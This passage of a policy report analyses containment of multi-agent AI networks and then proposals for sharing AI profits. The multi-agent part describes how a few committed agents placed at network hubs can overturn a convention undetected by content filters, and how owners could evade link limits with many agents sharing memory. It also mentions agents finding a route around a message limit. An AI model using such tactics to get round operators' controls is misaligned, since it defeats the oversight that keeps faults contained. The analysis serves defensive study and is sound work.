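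Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents doesn't reduce this shared risk, and they recommend limiting how many firms depend on any one model. Copying can make the damage worse. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the total doubles, because $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. The analysis shows how such failures could happen, but it doesn't estimate their likelihood because its numbers are illustrative.

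Prices can also carry a fault from one agent to another. If a compromised agent drives down a share price, other agents may sell in response. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that these other agents amplify the damage even though they are working correctly. A trading halt would help, but cutting the message links between the agents wouldn't, because they all read the same price.

### How agents settle on a convention

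An agent can use a stolen password after receiving it once, but adopting a habit usually takes repeated contact, so the epidemic threshold is a poor guide to how habits spread. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied how habits spread with an exercise called the naming game. Two agents meet and each chooses one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". Both gain if the words match and lose a smaller amount if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole population.

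Running live models at this scale would have cost too much, so the researchers used policies that earlier work had extracted from four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. A policy is a table of how likely the model is to choose each word after every possible memory. Using these tables, the researchers could simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, test 11 pairs of words and run each condition up to 1,000 times.

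The experiments compared four network shapes. In the fully connected network, any agent could meet any other. In the most uneven one, agents averaged 8.6 links, and a few hubs had up to 100 (with 10,000 agents). A more even network averaged 4.8 links per agent, and in the sparsest network every agent had exactly four.

For three of the four models, agreement came fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the four-link one. QwQ took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long with four links per agent as in the fully connected network, depending on the words, but never more than 1.8 times as long with 16 links. An operator who wanted to slow the spread of a bad convention substantially would therefore have to keep the network very sparse. Llama didn't follow the pattern, and for three pairs of words the order was reversed.

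The shape of the network occasionally changed the result as well as the speed of agreement. With GPT-4o, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs in the fully connected network, while "short" won at least 94.5% in the four-link network. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. Large populations of Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old" when fully connected, but they did in the two sparsest networks. Limiting connections could therefore change what a group of agents ends up doing, which tests of a single agent would not reveal.

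### How many agents can overturn a convention

Passaro and colleagues then measured how many committed agents it takes to change an established convention. They started with 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and replaced some of them with committed agents, which always used the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical share across models and word pairs.

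| Where the committed agents are | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Placed at random | 16% | 13% |
| At the agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

On the most uneven network, about 260 committed agents at the hubs had the same effect as about 1,600 at random positions or 3,500 at the least connected ones. In every condition, attacking the hubs took no more agents than attacking random positions. The attack requires no jailbreak or malicious message. The committed agents only keep using their preferred word, so a filter for dangerous content would find nothing.

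With committed agents at random positions, most networked populations were easier to convert than fully connected ones. Here are the medians for the sparsest network and the fully connected one. The preferred word is the one agents normally settle on when fully connected.

| Model | Overturning the preferred word: four links | Fully connected | Overturning the other word: four links | Fully connected |
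|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The study didn't test why, but uneven exposure is a likely explanation. If 12% of agents in a fully connected population are committed, every agent meets a committed one in about 12% of its interactions. The chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed is only about 1.4%, so the majority keeps reinforcing the old word.

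In a network where each agent has four links and the same 12% of agents are committed, about 7% of agents have two or more committed neighbours. An agent with two committed neighbours meets them in half of its interactions, so there is a 50% chance that they made up at least three of its last five partners. Such agents probably switch early and put pressure on their own neighbours, so the new word can spread outward from a few places. Having a fixed set of neighbours can also protect the old word if they all still use it, which may be why Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn on sparse networks.

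Fewer links can therefore slow the spread of a convention but also make it easier to overturn. The case for fewer links is strong for stolen passwords or attack code, because one successful message is enough to pass them on. But a sparse network could also let a small group of careless agents gradually lead their neighbours to abandon habits such as checking another agent's work before using it.

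Hubs make a network more vulnerable both to infection and to attacks on its conventions. Capping their links helps against infection, but the effect on conventions is mixed. On the more even network, the critical share was 6% instead of 3% at the hubs, but 13% instead of 16% at random positions. The networks also differed in their average number of links, so the cap alone may not explain these differences. Vetting the agents that occupy hubs would address the attack that needs the fewest agents, without removing any links.

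Real agent networks have hubs. Passaro and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents, forming communities with a highly hierarchical structure. A platform like this could check its most connected accounts first, since a few hundred of them may matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

All four models are far behind the current frontier, and choosing between two words is much simpler than most of what agents do. An agent with a fixed policy also can't ask why another agent keeps insisting on a different word, as a newer model might. The results also varied widely. Even with no committed agents, Llama populations that initially agreed on "her" or "short" abandoned the word on nearly every network, while in 27 of the combinations of model, words, network and placement, the old word survived until at least 95% of the population was committed.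 The study is good evidence that position matters, but its percentages don't predict how many agents could overturn a real safety rule.

### A separate economy for agents

Limits on connections can also apply to the boundary between agents and people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define the permeability of this boundary as the extent to which events among trading agents can affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, as companies connect their agents to ordinary shops, banks and markets.

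They worry most about a failure that spreads faster than people can react. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. A similar collapse among agents would do little harm in a sealed economy, but in a permeable one it could affect people's savings and employers. However, a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents are valuable only if they can do something for people outside it.

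One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose an exchange pays out at most $1 million a day. If a fault creates billions in false credits and staff take three days to notice, the exchange will have paid out at most $3 million. The cap would also block withdrawals by honest businesses once the daily limit was reached. It would not prevent harm that involves no payment, such as an agent leaking a customer's medical records.

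Tomašev and colleagues also propose automated overseers that monitor transactions and can freeze an agent or a payment. People would review only the hardest cases. Freezing is less disruptive than a permanent limit because it affects agents only when something looks wrong. But the overseer has to detect the problem first, and if it runs on the same model as the agents it monitors, it may miss the same problems they do.

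No single company can set the permeability of the whole economy. A bank that refuses to deal with agents reduces its exposure, but its customers may move to a bank that accepts agents. The paper describes this as a collective action problem, which suggests that a regulator or an industry agreement would have to set the limit.

The paper also calls for open standards that let agents from different companies work together, and warns against "walled gardens" that keep them apart. This partly conflicts with containing failures, because a common standard makes it easier for agents to connect and therefore for faults to spread. Separate markets with supervised links between them might be a reasonable compromise. The paper recommends trying limited agent economies first, for example to manage a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles.

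### Connections that change

An operator has to know which connections exist before limiting them. An agent may contact a supplier's agent once, finish the job and never contact it again, so a map of current connections can be badly incomplete.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) uses a simulated network of 16,384 nodes to show how misleading a single inspection can be. Each node has one link at a time and changes partner in a fixed cycle of 14 steps. No link joins the two halves of the network at 13 of those steps, so an inspector who looked once would usually conclude that the halves were separate. But something that starts at one node can reach nearly all the others in 14 steps, and keeping the halves apart permanently requires blocking 8,192 links.

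A few permanent links make what the inspector sees more misleading. When Takashita added a ring of them, the inspector usually saw only two of the 8,194 links between the halves and might have believed that blocking those two was enough.

This network was designed to change its links constantly, and most networks change much less. In records of connections between the networks that make up the Internet, the number of links to block over two years was at most twice the number estimated from a single snapshot. Agent networks could fall anywhere between these cases. For instance, if an accounting agent sends payments only on the last day of the month, a snapshot from any other day would show no link between it and the bank.

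Changing partners can also speed up agreement. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, agents typically reached a convention 14% faster than with fixed neighbours. Operators who want to slow the spread of behaviour should limit how often agents change partners, as well as how many they have at once.

Takashita recommends basing containment on every existing path rather than on observed traffic. For agents, that means checking their permissions. If an agent holds a password for a payment system, the operator should count the two as connected even if the agent has never used the password.

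### Restrictions already in use

Financial regulators already restrict automated trading, whether or not the software is an AI agent. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. These measures limit what agents can do to a market without controlling whom they communicate with, so they are useful against faults that spread through prices.

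Some online platforms restrict agents more directly. In February 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to ban AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay permits them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser shopped on Amazon while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. A platform may also have a commercial reason to keep out a rival's shopping agent, so such a ban is only weak evidence that the agent is dangerous.

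These rules cover trading and shopping, and none sets a general limit on which agents may communicate. Tomašev and colleagues mention a much stricter option from earlier research, which is to make transactions with unregistered agents illegal. A regulator could then remove a misbehaving agent from the network by withdrawing its registration.

### What agents lose when they can't cooperate

Agents can correct each other's mistakes only if they can communicate. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network has enough links for this but too few for errors to multiply. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own. An agent that adopts the majority answer among itself and its neighbours needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

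The maximum safe number of links depends on how readily agents believe a false claim. With the example's other assumptions, agents that accept one in three of the false claims they receive can have up to 24 links before errors start to multiply, so any number from 16 to 24 works. If they accept two in three, the limit falls to 12, which is below the 16 needed for accuracy. The operator would then have to make the agents more sceptical to get a network that is both accurate and safe.

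The calculation probably overstates the benefit of voting, because it treats agents' mistakes as independent. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistake, and 16 neighbours that are all wrong for the same reason provide no correction. Linking each agent to fewer neighbours, built on different models, might work better.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small test with six copies of the model Grok 4.3. They planted a false answer in one copy and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two links to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, while the share of neighbours that accepted it stayed at a third. But the researchers had shown each copy how reliable every source was, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more links expose more agents to a false answer, but it doesn't show how readily agents normally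 accept one.

A cap on messages may preserve more cooperation than a cap on links. Suppose an infected agent can send 12 messages a day and each has a 5% chance of infecting a new agent. It infects 0.6 agents a day on average, whether it messages the same 12 partners every day or a different 12. Similarly, Niu and colleagues prove that if every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its partners, adding partners doesn't change the threshold at which errors begin to multiply. But the cap has to count recipients, because one post on a public board can reach everyone.

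### Enforcing a limit

A company that runs all the agents in a network can route their messages through one service and block every other channel. Even then, agents may find another route, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Their message board connected about 1,200 agents, which makes about 719,400 possible pairs. A limit of four links per agent would have allowed at most about 2,400 connected pairs.

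Limits on connections are much harder to enforce when agents belong to different companies, because nobody sees the whole network. A company may not want to reveal its suppliers to a competitor or a regulator. A company that restricts its own agents also bears all the disadvantages, while much of the benefit goes to others. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can ignore a limit set by the model's developer.

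Owners could also get around a limit by running more agents. If a rule allows four links per agent, a company that wants 40 can register ten agents and give them a shared memory. An instruction that infects the memory then reaches all ten, so together they act as a hub with 40 links. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a similar trick, the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities to claim more than a fair share of resources. They suggest credentials proving that a unique person is behind an account. A limit on connections would need a comparable check on companies, and would have to count the links of all an owner's agents together.

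## Sharing exceptional profits: the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Release rules and isolation can reduce the harm an AI system does, but they have little effect on who gets the profits. If AI took over a large share of human work, one or two companies might earn more than any business ever has, and most of that money would go to their shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of such profits. The promise would be voluntary but legally binding. A company would owe large sums only if its annual pre-tax profits exceeded about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

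The proposal includes a sample schedule, which its authors offer as a starting point.

| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. Suppose gross world product is $120 trillion and a company earns $2.4 trillion, or 2% of it. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% on the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% on the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion, or about 10% of its profits. If it earned $1.2 trillion it would owe 0.9% of its profits, and if it earned $12 trillion it would owe about 18%.

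When the proposal came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the 1% bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of GWP. The authors found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

### What today's AI companies would owe

Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing. With GWP at $120 trillion, payments start at annual profits of $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year, which would be below the threshold even if Anthropic had no costs. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

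OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. The profits of more profitable companies, such as Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, may already exceed the first threshold, but these companies would owe little at a rate of 1%. A company with profits of $200 billion would owe $800 million.

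The amount a company owes under the Windfall Clause can depend heavily on the definition of profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $80.7 billion before tax in the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference came from convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar financing, which Anthropic had to record as more costly when its valuation rose. Under the same accounting, a fall in valuation could produce a large paper profit, and a company that had signed the Clause might then owe a share of money it never received.

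### Why an early promise is cheap

A company that signs early promises money it will probably never owe, and would owe only far in the future. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under the schedule, and with their forecast of GWP, it would owe $488 billion a year. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year until it is due, because companies value distant money less. In billions of dollars, the promise then costs

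$$0.01 \times \sum_{t=41}^{\infty} 488 \times 0.9^{t} \approx 0.65.$$

That is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The more usual way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum.

The cost rises quickly as the windfall gets closer and more likely. If the same company had a 20% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the promise would cost about $414 billion by the usual method. The authors therefore called their project time-sensitive.

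Signing the clause could still be affordable, but it would now cost much more than it would have in 2019. Anthropic is valued at about $1.3 trillion, so it would have to make about $130 billion a year for investors to earn 10% a year from profits alone. That is already above the first threshold, though the 20% rate would apply only to profits about nine times as high.

### Making the promise binding

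Courts don't always enforce a promise to give money away, because a contract normally requires each side to provide something. The organisation receiving the money could solve this by taking on duties in return, such as publicising the company's donations. Many US courts will also enforce a promise to a charity if the donor should have expected the charity to rely on it. California and New York require that someone actually relied on it, and O’Keefe and colleagues think setting up an organisation to distribute the money would be enough. The small payments in the 1% bracket would help too, because a company that had paid for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

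Shareholders might object that directors have a duty to act in the company's interest. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, donations must be reasonable, and judges treat the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. The $250.8 billion payment would slightly exceed that. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't mean they were unreasonable pay when he received them. Directors would also need to expect some benefit from signing, such as easier recruitment or a lower risk of hostile regulation.

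This is a reasonable reading of the law, but no court appears to have ruled on such a clause. The argument also gets weaker as the expected cost rises, so it supports signing early much better than signing just before a windfall.

A company might also break the promise deliberately. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis under English law, argues that this would often be cheaper than paying. Suppose a company owes $250.8 billion, thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would make it pay, and expects $1 billion in legal costs. Refusing to pay would cost it about $101 billion on average. According to the analysis, judges might also dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award very little.

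That problem is serious if the company breaks the promise before the profits arrive, for example by selling its technology. It is probably smaller afterwards, because the court could calculate the debt from the company's accounts. The analysis recommends promising shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

### Moving or postponing profits

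O'Keefe and colleagues address three ways a company could hide profits. It could move them to a subsidiary, but the Clause would count the profits of the whole group. It could pay them out to shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, including what it owes under the Clause. It could also sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

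For example, suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and shareholders would keep $1 trillion of that after the Clause. A $2 trillion offer looks better, but the company would owe a share of that under the Clause too. However, this reply works only if both sides know what the technology is worth. A company could sell or license it years earlier, when few people expected a windfall and the price was low.

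Spending on expansion is harder to police. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. A company that keeps spending its revenue on expansion could become the largest in the world while reporting little profit. It would never gain by earning less, because the clause takes well under 100% of profits at every level, but it could gain by postponing its profits. "The Windfall Clause" suggests that a clause based on market value might work better, since shareholders would object if managers held the share price down. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

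Staff can also leave and start a company that has made no promises about its profits. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that seven former OpenAI researchers and engineers founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's promises did not bind them.

### Competing with companies that don't sign

Investors may prefer a company that hasn't signed the Windfall Clause. If two companies were equally likely to earn $2.4 trillion, the one that had signed would keep about 10% less. It might find it harder to raise money, which would make a less public-spirited competitor more likely to win.

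O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. Their best answer is to give the recipients shares instead of cash, and to let the company sell new investors preferred shares that are paid first. New investors would lose little, and existing shareholders would bear most of the cost. They accept that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid giving companies and investors bad incentives.

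*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the same problem with a model of companies racing to build very powerful AI. If the winner has to share the prize, companies have less reason to skip safety work to win. In the model, companies benefit from joining the clause under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous.

The companies most likely to owe money under the Windfall Clause may be the least willing to sign it, because directors who expect a windfall soon have the most to lose. The 2020 proposal acknowledges this and treats a company's signature as evidence that its directors don't expect a windfall.

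### Who receives the money

If the donor company chose the recipients, its board would be spending sums as large as some national budgets. O'Keefe and colleagues want a separate organisation to receive the money and sketch three versions. In the first, a panel of experts would fund the projects that do the most good per dollar. The second is a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay for uses of AI that advance the United Nations' development goals. Companies could have some influence, because otherwise they might not sign the clause.

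A trust that divided $250.8 billion equally would pay each person about $30 a year. That would help the world's poorest people but wouldn't replace anyone's wages, so the expert panel would probably use a sum this size better. But the panel would need more supervision. In the US, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and they have little incentive to do so. The Windfall Clause report therefore suggests giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue the managers.

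Governments could tax the windfall instead, which would be more democratic and easier to enforce. *The Windfall Clause* responds that a national tax would mostly help citizens of the country that collects it, which is likely to be rich already. The paper would accept a well-designed and widely accepted global tax as a replacement for the Clause. It also concedes that the Clause shares only the profits from advanced AI and leaves control of the technology in private hands.

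### OpenAI's profit cap

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest real trial is the profit cap that OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 proposal, adopted in 2019. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that outsiders could invest in. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

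OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the well-known 100x cap on first-round returns did not necessarily apply to OpenAI's most important investor.

The cap could take effect much sooner than the Clause, because it depended on each investor's return and not on the size of the company's profits. If OpenAI issued no new shares, someone who invested when it was worth $3 billion would have 100 times their investment on paper once it was worth $300 billion. Someone who invested at $30 billion would reach that return at $3 trillion.

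OpenAI may have planned to raise the cap well before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not confirmed. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

### What the Foundation received instead

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Money was a major reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure.

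The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued them at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* puts the stake at 26%, plus a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a certain level. Microsoft got 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

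Whether this was a good trade for the Foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had entitled investors to $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. (The real total isn't public.)

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
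| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example the Foundation does better with shares unless OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. Above that it does worse, especially in the extreme cases the cap was meant for. These cases no longer look far-fetched, since The Paypers reports that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. The warrant would make up some of the loss, but new share sales would add to it. If new investors bought 10% of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would shrink to 23.4%.

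The stake still compares well with the Windfall Clause, because 26% of profits is more than the clause's sample schedule would take until a company's profits exceeded about 13% of gross world product. The stake also gains value from ordinary profits, which is one attraction of proposals for public shareholdings. But the Foundation receives cash only if OpenAI pays dividends or the Foundation sells shares, and selling could weaken its influence.

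### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of enriching themselves from a charity. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he stood to gain commercially if he won.

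On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

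O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a similar time limit to protect the Clause, because shareholders would generally have only three years after signing to challenge it. In Musk's case, the limit protected the company from a donor. OpenAI had moved away from its original structure gradually, which made it hard for a supporter to know when to sue. A Windfall Clause with annual payments should be easier to enforce, since everyone would know when a payment was missed.

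### Why the cap didn't last

OpenAI's profit cap lasted about six and a half years and apparently ended before any investor had reached it. OpenAI could renegotiate the cap, so it didn't have to break its promise. The nonprofit that would have received the excess profits also controlled the company, and the company needed money from investors who wanted the cap gone. Two state attorneys general took part in the 18-month negotiations, and their involvement may have helped the nonprofit get a large stake in the company.

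This is only one case, but Anthropic similarly dropped its pledge to pause development. Both companies gave up a voluntary promise when keeping it could have cost them money or weakened their position against competitors. A developer that signed a Windfall Clause would face the same pressure each time it raised money.

The Clause would probably last longer than the cap if the company owed the money to an independent organisation, which could refuse to renegotiate. But that organisation might still agree to give up its claim. If the claim had a 5% chance of paying $1 trillion, it would be worth $50 billion on average, so the organisation's managers would have good reason to accept $100 billion in shares for it. If the company then made the exceptional profits the Clause was meant to cover, the public would have lost its share of them.

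## Public stakes in AI companies: the Sanders bill, the 5% plan and Anthropic's fund

Shares have a price as soon as investors expect profits, so a public fund that owns them doesn't have to wait for earnings as large as those in the Windfall Clause. Three designs for such a fund appeared in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to take half of every large AI company, OpenAI has suggested that each leading developer hand over 5%, and Anthropic is putting 5% of its own shares into a fund inside the company.

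### Half of each company, in new shares

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would make companies pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the Treasury with half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones rather than hand over 50. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

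The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, "AI services" or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that these categories cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

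The threshold is abrupt. A robotics company with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake in itself, even if it was losing money. Splitting in two wouldn't help, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. A company near the threshold might turn customers away to stay below it.

Companies that also have other businesses would get 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Axios doubts that a large technology company can tell the two apart. Google, for example, uses AI to answer ordinary searches. Read literally, the separation rule might also stop Amazon and Google from keeping their shares in Anthropic.

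Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. If a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the government, raised $10 billion, the new investors would own $10 billion of the resulting $110 billion company and the government $55 billion. The other private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion, a heavy loss in an industry that keeps raising money for computing. Companies would probably borrow more instead of issuing shares.

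### Who would vote the government's shares

A new body of seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three), and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in the companies covered, and would have to wait five years after leaving before working for one.

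The commission would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as those votes allowed. Its directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. With half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

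Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause in his bill makes this harder. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could push for longer safety tests at one developer. Making all the developers pause together would hurt each one least, but a court might well call that coordination. American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that directors with identical goals will coordinate despite the clause.

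### Where the $7 trillion comes from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office bases its estimate on "current valuations" without listing the companies or explaining the method. If half of the sector is worth $7 trillion, the whole sector is worth $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion. Together these make up roughly half of the $14 trillion. The rest would have to come from other chipmakers and from the AI businesses inside companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Those businesses have no share price of their own, and the estimate could easily be wrong by trillions depending on how much of them it counts.

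The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, less running costs. That is up to $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, which matches Sanders's promise of "more than $1,000". But Congress would have to approve the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead.

The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill says only that no payout shall require the fund to sell shares, which is slightly weaker than the ban on sales that Axios describes. Even so, the fund would depend mainly on dividends. For it to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay any dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If dividends across the sector averaged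 0.5% of the companies' value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January, but a smaller version of the idea has support in the industry and the White House.

### The 5% plan

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, reported that Altman and other executives had privately suggested that each leading US developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. The Alaska fund invests the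 state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend.

The developers might include Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it wasn't clear that any of them would agree. The talks were "conceptual", and a deal might need an act of Congress. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) values OpenAI's own 5% at about $42.6 billion. That is $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would give each person $5 annually. The plan would need the other developers to join, or enormous growth, to noticeably raise anyone's income.

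OpenAI would also benefit from giving up shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants to win over the public or Trump, or to secure government contracts. He first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to a CNBC report that Avcioglu cites, so the government's delay of GPT-5.6 can't have prompted it, though the delay did give OpenAI another reason to want support in Washington.

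Trump has praised the idea without committing to a plan. He called US stakes in AI giants "a beautiful thing", and in June he promised a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public", according to Prospect. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a Semafor report that officials had discussed two options, a sovereign wealth fund and "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The administration had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

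The fund doesn't exist yet. Trump called for a US sovereign wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that an executive order can't create one, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it listed its shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as a new entity within the company that will start with 5% of the shares and may receive more if the company's valuation reaches certain milestones. Anthropic says it might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and mentions AI's effects on jobs as a problem that may need bolder spending.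 It expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good, counting the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, and a programme that matches shares donated by staff.

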